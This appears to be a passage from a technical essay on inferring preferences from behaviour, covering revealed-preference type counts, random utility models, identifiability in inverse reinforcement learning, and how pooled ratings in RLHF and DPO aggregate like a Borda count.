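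Finding the smallest number of types by trial and error soon becomes impractical. Cosaert (2019), in *What Types are There?*, treats this as a graph-colouring problem. Each person is a dot, and a line joins any two people whose choices together violate the weak axiom. The smallest number of types is the fewest colours needed to give joined dots different colours. With two goods, this is also the smallest number under GARP. With more goods, it may be too low because it ignores conflicts that appear only in chains of three or more purchases.

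Cherchye, Saelens and Tuncer, in *From unobserved to observed preference heterogeneity*, use these counts to measure how much of the difference between people an observed characteristic describes. For sex, they count the types among men and among women separately, add the two counts, and divide by the count for everyone together. In one of their hypothetical examples, all men share one set of preferences and all women share another, so there are two types overall, one in each group, and the ratio is 1. If sex described none of the differences, each group would contain as many types as the whole population and the ratio would be 2. They can therefore compare characteristics before deciding how to group people, even with only one choice per person.

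### Tests that have little chance of finding differences

Famulari (1995) found that the purchases of similar households were generally consistent with shared preferences. This result could mean that similar households want the same things, or that the test was unlikely to detect their differences.

In the milk and juice example, suppose the household in town 2 had £30 to spend. Any basket costing £30 there would cost at least £15 in town 1, so the household in town 1, with £12, could not have afforded it. The two purchases could not conflict, however different the households' preferences were. This problem is common in survey data, where total spending often varies far more than prices do. Echenique, Lee and Shum point out that GARP tests can then have little power to detect violations. Famulari tried to avoid the problem by comparing baskets with similar total costs.

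Castillo and Freer, in *Revealed Differences*, show how much the number of preference types found can depend on having several choices from each person. They used data from an experiment in which 1,182 Dutch adults each made 25 choices about how to divide a budget between two assets. Only one asset would pay out, each was equally likely to be the one that did, and their prices varied at random. When Castillo and Freer treated all 29,550 choices as coming from different people, Crawford and Pendakur's method found 11 types. When they kept each person's 25 choices together and used a method of their own, they found 131.

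The two counts are not fully comparable. Crawford and Pendakur's method assumes that everyone chooses consistently, but many of the participants did not. Castillo and Freer allow for this by first measuring how inconsistent each person's choices are, as the share of the budget that the person would have to be wasting. They then pool the choices of two people, and count the two as different if the pooled choices are more inconsistent than either person's alone.

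Two sets of choices may look more inconsistent when pooled, even if the same person made both, because there are more chances for a conflict. Castillo and Freer estimated this effect by comparing samples of 25 choices with the full 50 that each participant made in an earlier experiment at Berkeley. When they required two people to differ by more than the median increase in that experiment, the number of types fell from 131 to 90. When they used the 95th percentile, a much stricter threshold, it fell to 35. Two other measures of inconsistency gave 17 and 5 types at the strictest threshold, though they consider the measure that gave 5 unreliable. These results are strong evidence against a single shared set of preferences, but they do not establish how many there are.

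Stronger assumptions about rationality can also make people look more alike. Castillo and Freer found 85 types instead of 131 when they assumed that nobody would choose a plainly worse option, such as putting more money into the more expensive of two equally likely assets. The number fell to 30 when they also assumed that people avoid risk that brings no extra expected return. Many participants broke these rules in their own choices, so pooling their choices with someone else's added little further inconsistency, which hid differences between them.

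### How well demographic groups capture preferences

Castillo and Freer also asked whether demographic characteristics explain which pairs of people differ. The identities of the two people in a pair explained about 33% of the variation, because some people's choices conflict with almost everyone else's, while others' choices conflict with those of few people. Adding whether the two were alike in sex, age, education and income left the figure at 33%.

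In this comparison, two people of the same sex, age group, education and income are hardly less likely to conflict than you would expect from how often each of them conflicts with people in general. That is a problem for anyone who uses one person's choice to fill in the missing choice of a demographically similar person. Sex and income may still influence preferences, but the comparison cannot show how much either would explain alone, because a person's identity already accounts for the average effect of all their characteristics.

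In random samples of 500 people, Castillo and Freer found an average of 48.5 types among men, 45.8 among women and 54.6 in mixed groups. The higher number in mixed groups suggests that some types occur in only one sex, but most of the variety was present within each sex.

Counting types treats two people as either the same or different. *How different are we?* (Surana, 2025) instead measures the distance between their preferences as the share of pairs of options that they rank in opposite orders. If one person prefers milk to juice and juice to water, and another prefers juice to milk and milk to water, they disagree about one pair out of three. Purchases rarely reveal a complete ranking, so Surana calculates the smallest and largest distances compatible with what each person bought. The largest distance matters because the smallest will often be zero for two people whose choices could not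 have revealed a disagreement.

Surana applied this method to the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running US survey that follows the same families. Because the survey has several observations of each person, Surana could group people whose preferences appeared similar. These groups predicted purchases outside the sample much more accurately than groups based on observed characteristics.

### Letting everyone have different preferences

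Another approach is to let every household have its own preferences and test only the choices of the population as a whole. A *random utility model* assumes that the distribution of preferences in the population stays the same when prices change. Daniel McFadden and Marcel Richter worked out which patterns of choice such a population could produce, and Yuichi Kitamura and Jörg Stoye developed a statistical test of the model for household surveys.

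Suppose that each of the two towns has many households, that every household spends £12, and that preferences have the same distribution in both towns. In town 1, where juice is the more expensive drink, 30% of households buy more juice than milk. In town 2, where milk is the more expensive drink, 20% buy more milk than juice. All the other households buy more of the cheaper drink.

No household with consistent preferences would buy more of each town's more expensive drink. So the 30% and the 20% must be different households, and the remaining 50% would buy more of the cheaper drink in either town. Frame monotonicity similarly ruled out one of the four possible combinations of pension choices. If the percentages had been 60 and 50, at least 10% of households would have to buy more of the expensive drink in both towns, and the observer could reject the model.

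In general, the observer lists every combination of choices, one for each set of prices, that some consistent preferences could produce. The model fits if some mixture of these combinations reproduces the observed percentages. Baskets vary continuously, so Kitamura and Stoye divide each budget into segments at the points where it crosses the others, which makes the list finite. They reject the model if the best mixture misses the observed percentages by more than sampling error would explain.

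The same reasoning produces predictions for groups. Suppose both drinks cost £1.50 in a third town, where households again spend £12. The 30% who would buy more juice than milk when juice costs £2 would also do so here, since juice is cheaper and milk is more expensive. Likewise, the 20% who would buy more milk than juice when milk costs £2 would also do so here. The other 50% could do either. The model therefore predicts that between 30% and 80% of households would buy more juice than milk.

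Predictions about a single household range from certain to nearly useless. A household that bought more juice in town 1 would buy more juice in all three towns. A household that bought more milk in town 1 belongs to the other 70%, so it has a 29% chance (20 out of 70) of buying more milk in town 2. Its chance of buying more juice in the third town could be anywhere from zero to 71% (50 out of 70).

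Even these predictions assume that each household's preferences are stable. But a random utility model would fit equally well if each household's choices varied at random from one shopping trip to the next, as in one version of the A-or-B example. In that case, knowing what a household bought on one trip would not help predict what it buys on the next.

A population can also fit the model when everyone has the same preferences. Quah and Tserenjigmid (2026) consider consumers who share one utility function but pay different prices, perhaps because they use different shops, or who misjudge the prices they face (*Price Heterogeneity as a Source of Heterogeneous Demand*). The researcher records only an average price for each good and how much each consumer spends on it. If the spread of prices around that average stays the same over time, their model has exactly the same implications for the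 data as one in which preferences differ and everyone pays the same price.

Quah and Tserenjigmid show that shared preferences can explain any spending data if the only restriction on individual prices is that their average matches the recorded one. An observer who uses average prices may therefore find a conflict between two households that have the same preferences. Weak tests can cause the opposite error by missing real differences in preference.

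### The red bus and the blue bus

Assuming shared preferences can lead to large errors when a new option appears, even if the assumption fits the existing data perfectly. In the best-known example, associated with McFadden, half of commuters travel by car and half take a blue bus. The bus company then adds a red bus that runs at the same times on the same route, and nobody cares about the colour. We would expect the bus passengers to split evenly between the two buses, leaving 50% of commuters in cars and 25% on each bus.

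A standard model of such choices, the *logit* model, makes a different prediction. In its simplest form, every option *i* has a value *vᵢ* that is the same for everyone. Each commuter's choice also depends on a random component, drawn independently for each option. With the usual distribution for that component, the probability of choosing option *i* is

exp(*vᵢ*) / Σⱼ exp(*vⱼ*),

where the sum runs over all the available options. Developers of language models commonly fit the two-option version of this formula to raters' comparisons of answers.

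Half the commuters drive and half take the blue bus, so the two options must have the same value. The red bus has the same value as the blue one, so the formula gives each of the three options a third of the commuters. The model therefore predicts that introducing a second bus colour will make a third of drivers switch to the bus, reducing the car's share from 50% to 33%.

The error comes from a property called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. In this model, the ratio between the shares of two options depends only on the values of those two options, so a new option must take customers from all the others in proportion to their existing shares. The model therefore cannot represent a new bus that attracts mainly people who already take the bus.

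Suppose instead that half of commuters are drivers, who choose the car over a bus 99% of the time, and half are bus riders, who choose a bus over the car 99% of the time. Before the red bus arrives, the car's share is again 50%. After it arrives, applying the logit formula to each group gives the car 98% of drivers (99/101) and 0.5% of bus riders (1/199), or about 49% of all commuters. Each bus gets about 25%.

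The two models fit the original data equally well. Observing the same commuters on a second day would show which is right, but observing any number of new commuters once each would not. If everyone shares the same values and the random component changes daily, only half of the commuters would make the same choice on both days, compared with 98% if some are drivers and others are bus riders.

An analyst can get the right answer without assuming that commuters have different values, for example by correlating the random components for the two buses, so that a commuter who is unusually keen on one bus is equally keen on the other. But the analyst then has to know beforehand that people regard the buses as near substitutes, and can't learn this from a 50–50 split between the car and the blue bus.

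### Preferences before and after marriage

Economists often want to know how couples share their spending, for example to measure poverty among women and children. Household surveys usually record only the couple's combined purchases. To work out what each partner wants, many studies assume that married people have the same preferences as single people of the same sex. Hubner (2026), in *It's complicated*, tests this assumption without observing the same person both when single and when married.

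Hubner introduces the method with a married couple, Zeus and Hera, a single man, Apollo, and a single woman, Athena. The survey records what the couple and each single person bought over several periods with different prices. Hubner first checks that the couple's purchases could be a reasonable compromise between two people with consistent preferences. Hubner then replaces Zeus's preferences with those that Apollo's purchases reveal, and Hera's with those that Athena's purchases reveal. If no compromise between Apollo's and Athena's preferences could explain what the couple bought, then Zeus's preferences differ from Apollo's, or Hera's from Athena's, or both.

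In a real population, the observer doesn't know which single person, if any, has the same preferences as a given spouse. Hubner therefore considers every possible group of four and keeps those in which the single people's preferences could explain the couple's purchases. If married and single people have the same preferences, some mixture of these groups should reproduce the observed purchases of couples, single men and single women. This is the random utility test applied to groups of four instead of individual households.

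Hubner found evidence against the assumption in Dutch, Russian and Spanish surveys. In the main analysis, Hubner treated each good as consumed by only one partner and ignored the possibility that tastes affect total household spending. Results were more mixed without these simplifications. With goods that couples partly share, such as housing and energy, Hubner still rejected the assumption in most of the data, but only at the 10% significance level. When Hubner compared Dutch households that spent similar amounts relative to their income, the test rejected the assumption in more than half of the subgroups for private goods and about a quarter for shared goods. The subgroups' small size made differences harder to detect.

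Among Dutch couples who split their private spending equally, Hubner rejected the assumption for those with middle and high spending but not for those with low spending. Hubner's explanation is that low-spending households buy mostly necessities, so their budgets largely determine their choices whatever their tastes. If so, the test had little chance of detecting an effect of marriage on their preferences, even if there is one.

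Where Hubner does reject the assumption, the reason may be that people with certain tastes are more likely to marry, rather than that marriage changes preferences. Single people cannot stand in for spouses in either case. To find out whether marriage changes preferences, researchers would need to follow the same people from before their weddings to afterwards.

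## Inferring a person's goals from behaviour in one environment

Even an observer who follows one person for years may not learn what that person wants, because people do many things mainly for what they lead to. Someone who walks to the station every morning may enjoy the walk, or may only want to catch the train. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is a group of machine-learning methods for inferring a person's goals from a record of their behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a goal and searches for behaviour that achieves it.

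The usual model divides the person's environment into *states*, the situations they can be in, and *actions*, the things they can do in each state. Each action leads to other states with known probabilities. A *policy* gives the probability that the person takes each action in each state. A *reward function* assigns each action in each state a number for how much the person wants it for its own sake, and a *discount factor* between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count. With a discount factor of 0.5, a reward counts half as much if it comes one step later. The observer sees the policy and tries to recover the reward function, often to predict what the person would do in a different environment.

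### Many rewards explain the same behaviour

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described all the reward functions that make a given policy optimal. There are infinitely many, including one that is zero everywhere, since every policy is optimal under it. To choose among them, Ng and Russell looked for a reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the largest margin. That excludes the zero reward, but nothing in the behaviour suggests that people's real rewards maximise this margin.

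A model in which people choose better actions more often, but not always the best one, also rules out the zero reward for anyone whose choices are not evenly split. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) use such a model in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. It is the logit formula from the red bus example, except that the value of an action now includes the value of the future it leads to. They assume that the observer knows the person's exact policy, the discount factor and how random the person's choices are.

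Let π(*a*|*s*) be the probability that the person takes action *a* in state *s*, and T(*s′*|*s*,*a*) the probability that this leads to state *s′*. Let γ be the discount factor and λ the amount of randomness. A *value function* *v* gives each state a number for the total discounted reward that the person can expect from there on (plus, in this model, a small bonus for varying their actions). Cao and colleagues prove that the observer can choose any value function at all, and the reward

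r(*s*,*a*) = λ log π(*a*|*s*) + *v*(*s*) − γ Σ T(*s′*|*s*,*a*) *v*(*s′*),

where the sum runs over the possible next states *s′*, will produce exactly the observed policy. With *n* states and *k* actions, the reward function consists of *nk* numbers. The policy supplies only *n*(*k* − 1), because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. One number per state is left undetermined.

Suppose Ana is either at home or at the park, and each hour she can stay or go to the other place. Wherever she is, she chooses the park 80% of the time. Her discount factor is 0.5 and λ is 1. The table applies the formula with two different value functions.

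| Ana's action | Probability | Reward if *v* is 0 in both places | Reward if *v* is 0 at home and 4 at the park |
|---|---|---|---|
| At home, stay | 20% | −1.6 | −1.6 |
| At home, go to the park | 80% | −0.2 | −2.2 |
| At the park, stay | 80% | −0.2 | 1.8 |
| At the park, go home | 20% | −1.6 | 2.4 |

If both places have the same value, Ana usually does whatever she enjoys more at the time. If the park is worth 4 more, her usual choice is always the one she enjoys less at the time. In that case, she dislikes the walk to the park but makes it because she will enjoy the hours that follow. The observer could not tell which explanation is right, however long they watched her in this environment.

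The two explanations make different predictions if Ana's circumstances change. Suppose she is about to leave town and has one hour left, so where she ends up no longer matters. She will still choose the park 80% of the time if she simply enjoys choosing it, but only 35% of the time if she chooses it for the sake of later hours.

Many methods implicitly assume an answer to this question. Cao and colleagues point out that maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a widely used approach, in effect assumes that every state has the same value, as if people never thought ahead. An observer who applied it to Ana would conclude that she enjoys choosing the park.

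Behaviour in some environments reveals more about a person's goals than behaviour in others. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two small grids of white and grey squares that have the same reward but different layouts. A reward learned in the first grid works in both, but one learned in the second can fail in the first, even after unlimited feedback.

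### Adding a second environment or discount factor

Observing Ana during her last hour would settle the question. She would have no future to consider, which is equivalent to a discount factor of zero, so her choices would depend only on immediate reward. In an ordinary hour, the log odds that she chooses the park are log(80/20), or 1.39. If she chooses it 35% of the time in her last hour, the log odds fall to −0.61. The future must account for the difference of 2. Because future value counts for half, the park must be worth 4 more than home. The reward is then known except for a constant added to every number in the table, which would not affect her choices.

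Changing what Ana's actions lead to can also work. If her attempts to move between the two places sometimes failed and left her where she was, her response would show how much she cares about where she ends up. Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour under two discount factors, or in two environments, determines the reward up to a constant if the two differ in the right way. If the two are nearly alike, small errors in estimating the policy can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

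*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a condition that an observer can check. Each policy leaves one unknown value per state, so with *n* states, two policies leave 2*n* unknowns. Setting the two rewards equal gives one linear equation for every action in every state. The reward is determined up to a constant exactly when 2*n* − 1 of these equations are independent. The condition held in all 100 randomly generated pairs of environments tested, each with 18 states and five actions.

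When only the discount factor changes, the condition means that whenever states are not all assigned the same value, there is at least one state in which the choice of action affects the expected value of the next state. This is true for Ana, because staying and going lead to different places.

It fails if the state includes something that nobody's actions affect, such as the weather. We may learn from Ana's visits that she likes the park more on sunny days, but not how much she enjoys sunny days overall, because nothing she does makes the next day sunnier. Rolland and colleagues prove that in such cases, observing more people or environments would never determine the whole reward.

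An observer may not need to know a person's whole reward to predict their behaviour. In one of their simulations, wind pushed people around a grid, and behaviour under four different wind patterns was not enough to recover the reward. But the rewards that remained possible led to the same behaviour under new wind patterns, so the observer could still predict it correctly. Similarly, an observer can predict Ana's trips to the park without knowing how much she likes sunshine, though that would matter for predicting whether she would move somewhere sunnier.

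### When the second environment comes from a different person

Both theorems require the behaviour in the two environments to come from the same reward. Rolland and colleagues state their main results for two people, whom they assume to have the same reward. This is again an assumption of preference homogeneity, but they note that the results apply equally to one person whose environment changes.

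Suppose Ana simply enjoys choosing the park, but the observer never sees her last hour. The observer instead sees Ben in his last hour, when he chooses the park 35% of the time because he mildly prefers home. If the observer assumes that Ana and Ben share a reward, the only remaining explanation for the difference between their choices is that Ana has a future to think about. The observer then concludes that she dislikes the walk and predicts that she would choose the park 35% of the time in her last hour, but she would actually choose it 80% of the time.

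The observer can sometimes detect the mistake. Ana and Ben's choices give four equations, of which three are independent, so the observer can use the fourth to check whether any shared reward fits. Ben's choices pass this check because he is equally likely to choose the park from either place. If he went to the park from home 35% of the time but stayed there 50% of the time, no single reward could explain both people's behaviour. As with household purchases, finding no conflict does not prove that people are alike.

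Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, extend the pooling of several people's behaviour to cases where everyone makes mistakes, such as the raters whose comparisons of answers help train language models. The observer states in advance a limit on how far each person might fall short of the best possible behaviour, then keeps only the rewards under which everyone stays within their limit.

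Adding a person can shrink the set of remaining rewards but never enlarge it. The set is guaranteed to shrink if the new person spends enough time on actions that nobody else has taken and the observer's limit on that person's mistakes is tight enough. Kim and colleagues also prove that the observer can learn nearly as much as a perfect demonstrator would have revealed, even if none of the people observed is close to perfect. This requires their shortcomings to vary enough that every badly wrong reward conflicts with the limit on at least one person's mistakes.

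These guarantees depend on the limits being correct and on there being one true reward. A reward that is the same everywhere always remains in the set, since it makes all behaviour equally good, and Kim and colleagues need extra criteria to avoid selecting it. The set can therefore never become empty, so an observer gets no clear warning when people want different things. If one person always turned left at a junction, another always turned right, and the observer treated both as optimal, only rewards that make the two turns equally good would remain, and the observer would conclude that neither person cares which way they go.

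Another approach is to assume that each task has its own reward, but that a small set of shared functions can represent all the rewards. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this assumption to predict how behaviour observed in many tasks in one environment would change in another environment. If each task were a different person, people could want different things, but only in ways that these functions can express.

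### Following one person across tasks

In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) have a machine learn from the same person across a series of tasks, which avoids comparing people. They divide the reward into a known part that is specific to each task and an unknown part that reflects the person's own preferences and stays the same across tasks. When someone parks a car, for example, the task reward might be for getting into the space, while the person also cares about not boxing in neighbouring cars.

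If the learner can choose the tasks, it can find the unknown part quickly. In Amin and colleagues' proof, the person can either stay in a state or leave for a reference state worth zero, and the learner adds a known adjustment, either a bonus or a penalty, for staying. If the person stays, the state's reward plus the adjustment must be at least zero. The learner can halve the range of possible rewards with each demonstration by changing the adjustment. If the reward lies between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations are enough to find it to within 0.01. Each demonstration covers every state, so a larger environment does not require more demonstrations.

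When the learner cannot choose the tasks, it may never find the reward. If the same task comes up every day, the learner can copy the person perfectly while learning nothing about what they would do in other tasks. Amin and colleagues therefore bound the number of times the learner gets a task wrong. If the person demonstrates the right behaviour after each mistake, the number of mistakes grows at most in proportion to *d*² log(*d*/ε), where *d* is roughly the number of states and ε is the largest loss that the person will overlook. No method can guarantee fewer than about *d* log(1/ε) mistakes.

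*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relaxes the goal to finding a reward that works across a whole fixed list of environments, which may be possible even when the true reward remains uncertain. The learner has a limited number of queries and can choose environments only from that list.

Studying one person in this way requires assuming, as is usual with repeated observation, that the person's reward stays the same from task to task and that earlier demonstrations do not affect later ones. This replaces the assumption that different people share a reward.

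### Separating goals from mistakes

All of these results also assume something about how well people pursue their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could learn without such an assumption. They use *planner* to mean whatever turns a person's reward into behaviour, including the person's biases. The observer sees only the behaviour and must infer both the planner and the reward.

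Any reward can explain any behaviour if it is paired with the right planner. Ana's trips to the park are consistent with a love of parks and good planning, or with a hatred of parks and a planner that always does the opposite of what she wants. In general, reversing both the reward and the planner's response to it leaves the behaviour unchanged.

Observing Ana in more environments would not show which explanation is right, because both predict the same behaviour in all of them. The difference matters only to someone trying to give her what she wants, such as an assistant deciding whether to take her to the park or keep her away from it.

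Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour would favour useless explanations. One is that the person wants nothing and behaves as they do regardless. Another is that at each moment the person wants only to do exactly what they are doing. A third is that they want to avoid what they are doing and always choose what they want least. Each takes hardly more information to describe than the behaviour itself. A realistic explanation would need a lot of detail about human biases, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

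This part of the argument is open to question, because a realistic explanation could be very complicated and still be the shortest description of a person's behaviour, if goals and biases actually produce that behaviour. The useless explanations have to include a description of all the behaviour, so they can't be much shorter than the shortest such description. A physicist could likewise replace the laws of nature with a list of everything that has ever happened, but few people would conclude from this that simplicity is no guide to the laws.

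The objection is weaker against the reversed explanation, which is almost as simple as the original because reversing the reward and the planner takes only a short extra instruction. A preference for simplicity might make it somewhat less likely that Ana hates parks, but it could not make the observer confident that she likes them.

People regularly judge what others want and when they are making mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore do not conclude that the task is hopeless. They infer that people must share some assumptions not learned from observation, and call these *normative assumptions*. Goldin and Reck's consistency principle is an example, because enrolment records could never confirm that employees prefer what they would choose under both defaults.

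Asking people which of their choices were mistakes does not fully solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people often don't notice their own biases, and that their judgements about their values change with the order of the questions.

Researchers have since tried to learn the planner from cases where the reward is already known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) trains a model to infer rewards from new behaviour, using examples of flawed behaviour paired with the rewards behind it. This method allows people to have different goals but requires them to make mistakes in much the same way as the people in the training examples. Someone also has to supply the correct rewards for those examples.

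It may also help to observe the same person making better and worse decisions. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a person demonstrates a task without guidance, then again after the robot asks them to pay attention to features they seemed to neglect. In the model, the person's reward is the same in both demonstrations but their attention differs, so neglecting something in the first is weak evidence that they don't care about it. The request, like Goldin and Reck's simpler privacy controls, must change only how well people act on their preferences. If being told to watch the distance to a table edge makes someone care about it more, the robot will overestimate how much they cared before.

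## Anonymous ratings used to train language models

Companies that train language models learn much of what people want by asking raters which of two answers they prefer. Developers usually pool these ratings without tracking who gave which, and many raters contribute only a few. By January 2024, 90,000 people had cast about 240,000 votes on LM Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from different models. Aiyer and Shao (2026) point out in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* that this averages fewer than three votes per person. Developers fit a single reward function to all the ratings, as though one person had made every comparison. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) still describe this as the standard approach for the most advanced models in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*.

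### Fitting one reward to many raters

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the three usual steps of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a model to imitate good answers written by people. Raters then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward function to their choices. Finally, developers adjust the model to produce answers with higher rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the model trained in the first step.

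The *Bradley-Terry model* connects the ratings to the rewards. If r(*a*) is the reward of answer *a*, the probability that a rater prefers *a* to *b* is

exp(r(*a*)) / (exp(r(*a*)) + exp(r(*b*))) = σ(r(*a*) − r(*b*)),

where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*z*)). This is the logit formula from the red bus example with only two options. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 3 wins 95% of the time. Developers choose the reward function that makes the recorded ratings most likely.

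*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) uses the same formula but does not fit a separate reward function. Let π₀(*a*) be the probability that the starting model gives answer *a*, π(*a*) the probability after training, and β the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. For any reward function, the best model makes π(*a*) proportional to π₀(*a*) exp(r(*a*)/β). Rearranging this gives

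r(*a*) − r(*b*) = β log(π(*a*)/π₀(*a*)) − β log(π(*b*)/π₀(*b*)).

A model's probabilities therefore imply a reward. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of *a* and halves that of *b*, the implied difference in reward is log 4, so raters should prefer *a* 80% of the time. DPO adjusts the model until these implied percentages match the ratings as closely as possible. In the notation of *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), DPO minimises the average of −log σ(r(*w*) − r(*l*)), where *w* is the answer the rater preferred and *l* is the other one.

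Both methods assume that all raters have the same preferences, because r depends on the answer but not on the rater. Suppose instead that each type of rater *u* has its own reward function rᵤ. The share of raters who prefer *a* to *b* is then the average of σ(rᵤ(*a*) − rᵤ(*b*)) over all raters. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) points out that DPO treats this average as if it were σ of the average difference in reward. The two are equal if everyone agrees and close if people differ only slightly. They can be far apart when people disagree strongly, because σ flattens out as preferences get stronger.

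### Why a mixed group does not follow the formula

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a rater who prefers answer A to B with odds of 9 to 1, and B to C with odds of 9 to 1, must prefer A to C with odds of 81 to 1, because the odds multiply. Suppose half of all raters have these preferences and the other half are indifferent among the three answers. The model then fits each rater exactly, but it does not fit the group's combined ratings.

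| | Prefer A to B (%) | Prefer B to C (%) | Prefer A to C (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters with a preference | 90.0 | 90.0 | 98.8 |
| Indifferent raters | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Everyone | 70.0 | 70.0 | 74.4 |
| Best-fitting single reward | 65.7 | 65.7 | 78.6 |

The group's overall odds are 7 to 3 in each of the first two columns. If the group followed the formula, 84.5% would prefer A to C, but only 74.4% do. Shirali and colleagues use a similar mixture of two raters to prove that a single Bradley-Terry model cannot always represent a group.

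The last row shows the single reward that fits best when raters compare each pair equally often. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) analyze the general case in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* Unlimited pooled ratings are enough to determine what share of raters prefer each answer in every pair that raters compare. A single reward can reproduce those shares if and only if each answer can be assigned a positive number so that, for any two answers, the odds that raters prefer one to the other equal the ratio of their numbers. Otherwise, training finds the reward whose predictions are closest to the true shares on average, giving more weight to pairs that raters compare more often.

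### Ranking answers by how often they win

The best-fitting reward gets all three percentages in the table wrong, but it matches each answer's average win rate against the other two. For A, the average is 72.2% in both the fitted reward's predictions and the actual ratings. The averages match because otherwise the fit could be improved by raising the reward of an answer that won more often than predicted, or lowering the reward of one that won less often. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that the fitted reward always reproduces each answer's average win rate, apart from a small correction for a term that stops rewards from growing without limit.

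Pooled training ranks answers by how often they win on average, because an answer with a higher fitted reward also has a higher predicted win rate. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved this for RLHF and noted that it amounts to the *Borda count*, a voting rule in which a candidate gets one point each time a voter ranks them above a rival. Shirali and colleagues extended the result to DPO and to data in which some answers appear more often than others.

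The Borda winner may not be the majority's favourite. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank red first, green second and blue third, while three rank blue first, red second and green third. Red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2, so red wins even though three of the five like blue best. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters may have a reason to misreport their preferences. If the three people who like blue best pretended to like red least, blue would win with 6 points to green's 5 and red's 4.

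These results apply to unlimited ratings and a reward function that can give any number to any answer. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that the Borda result need not hold for more restricted reward functions. How developers collect ratings also matters. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that RLHF does follow the majority in each pair if a single rater labels each comparison.

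### Medium-length summaries

Shirali and colleagues give an example in which pooled training favours an answer that nobody strongly wants. A third of raters strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. The table shows each group's rewards and the win rates they imply.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters who like long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
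| Raters who like short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Raters who like medium summaries | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Average win rate against the other lengths | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

Medium summaries have the lowest average reward but the highest win rate. When raters compare a medium summary with a short one, two of the three groups prefer the medium one by 1 point and choose it 73% of the time. The third group prefers the short one by 3 points and chooses it 95% of the time. The third group's preference is three times as strong, but its choices are only about twice as far from an even split, so raters overall choose the medium summary slightly more often than the short one.

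The narrow margin in win rates understates the effect on the model. If the starting model produces each length equally often and β is 1, training on the average reward would reduce the share of medium summaries to 26%, whereas training on the pooled ratings would raise it slightly, to 34%. The developer also could not detect the problem from the ratings, because a single reward reproduces all three pairwise percentages in this example exactly. The ratings look just like those of a population in which everyone is almost indifferent to length.

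### How a third answer changes the ranking of the other two

An answer's average win rate depends on which other answers developers compare it with. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, half of raters give answers X, Y and Z rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other half give them 3, 9 and 4. Y has the highest average reward, at 5, followed by X at 4.5 and Z at 4.

When raters compare answers X and Y directly, 50.2% prefer Y. But X beats a third answer, Z, 57% of the time, while Y beats Z only 52% of the time, so comparisons with Z help X more than Y. If X and Y are equally common, pooled training ranks Y above X when Z makes up 2% of the answers that developers sample for comparison, but X above Y when Z makes up 4%. The ranking changes even though the raters' preferences stay the same, and collecting more ratings would not help.

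In all three pairs, most raters prefer the answer with the higher average reward, but pooled training can still rank X and Y in the wrong order. Siththaranjan and colleagues had already proved that this could happen. The ranking also depends on how randomly people choose. If Z is as common as X and Y, pooled training ranks X above Y, but it would rank Y above X if every rater's choices became more random, as they would if all differences in reward were halved.

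As in the red bus problem, near-copies of an answer can have the same effect as sampling it more often. A dataset might contain many versions of Z that differ by only a word or two, for example because one language model wrote them all. Procaccia and colleagues show that near-copies can substantially change the reward that standard RLHF learns, and propose giving less weight to answers that resemble many others. This weighting corrects for duplication but does not recover the average reward.

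### Strong preferences held by a minority

The Borda count also gives little weight to how strongly a minority feels. In a hypothetical example from Shirali and colleagues, 90% of raters give one answer a reward of 1, while the other 10% find it offensive and give it −10. All raters give the alternative 0.5. The alternative has the higher average reward, at 0.5 compared with −0.1, but 56% of ratings favour the offensive answer, so training on the pooled ratings ranks it higher. Changing −10 to −100 would make almost no difference to the ratings, since the minority already rejects the answer nearly every time.

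Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical chatbot that helps students apply to US colleges. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Training on all users' pooled ratings would teach the chatbot to mention the grants less often, which would slightly benefit the majority and seriously harm students who need the money. Siththaranjan and colleagues also note that a model trained to give more weight to strong preferences might cater to the people with the most extreme views.

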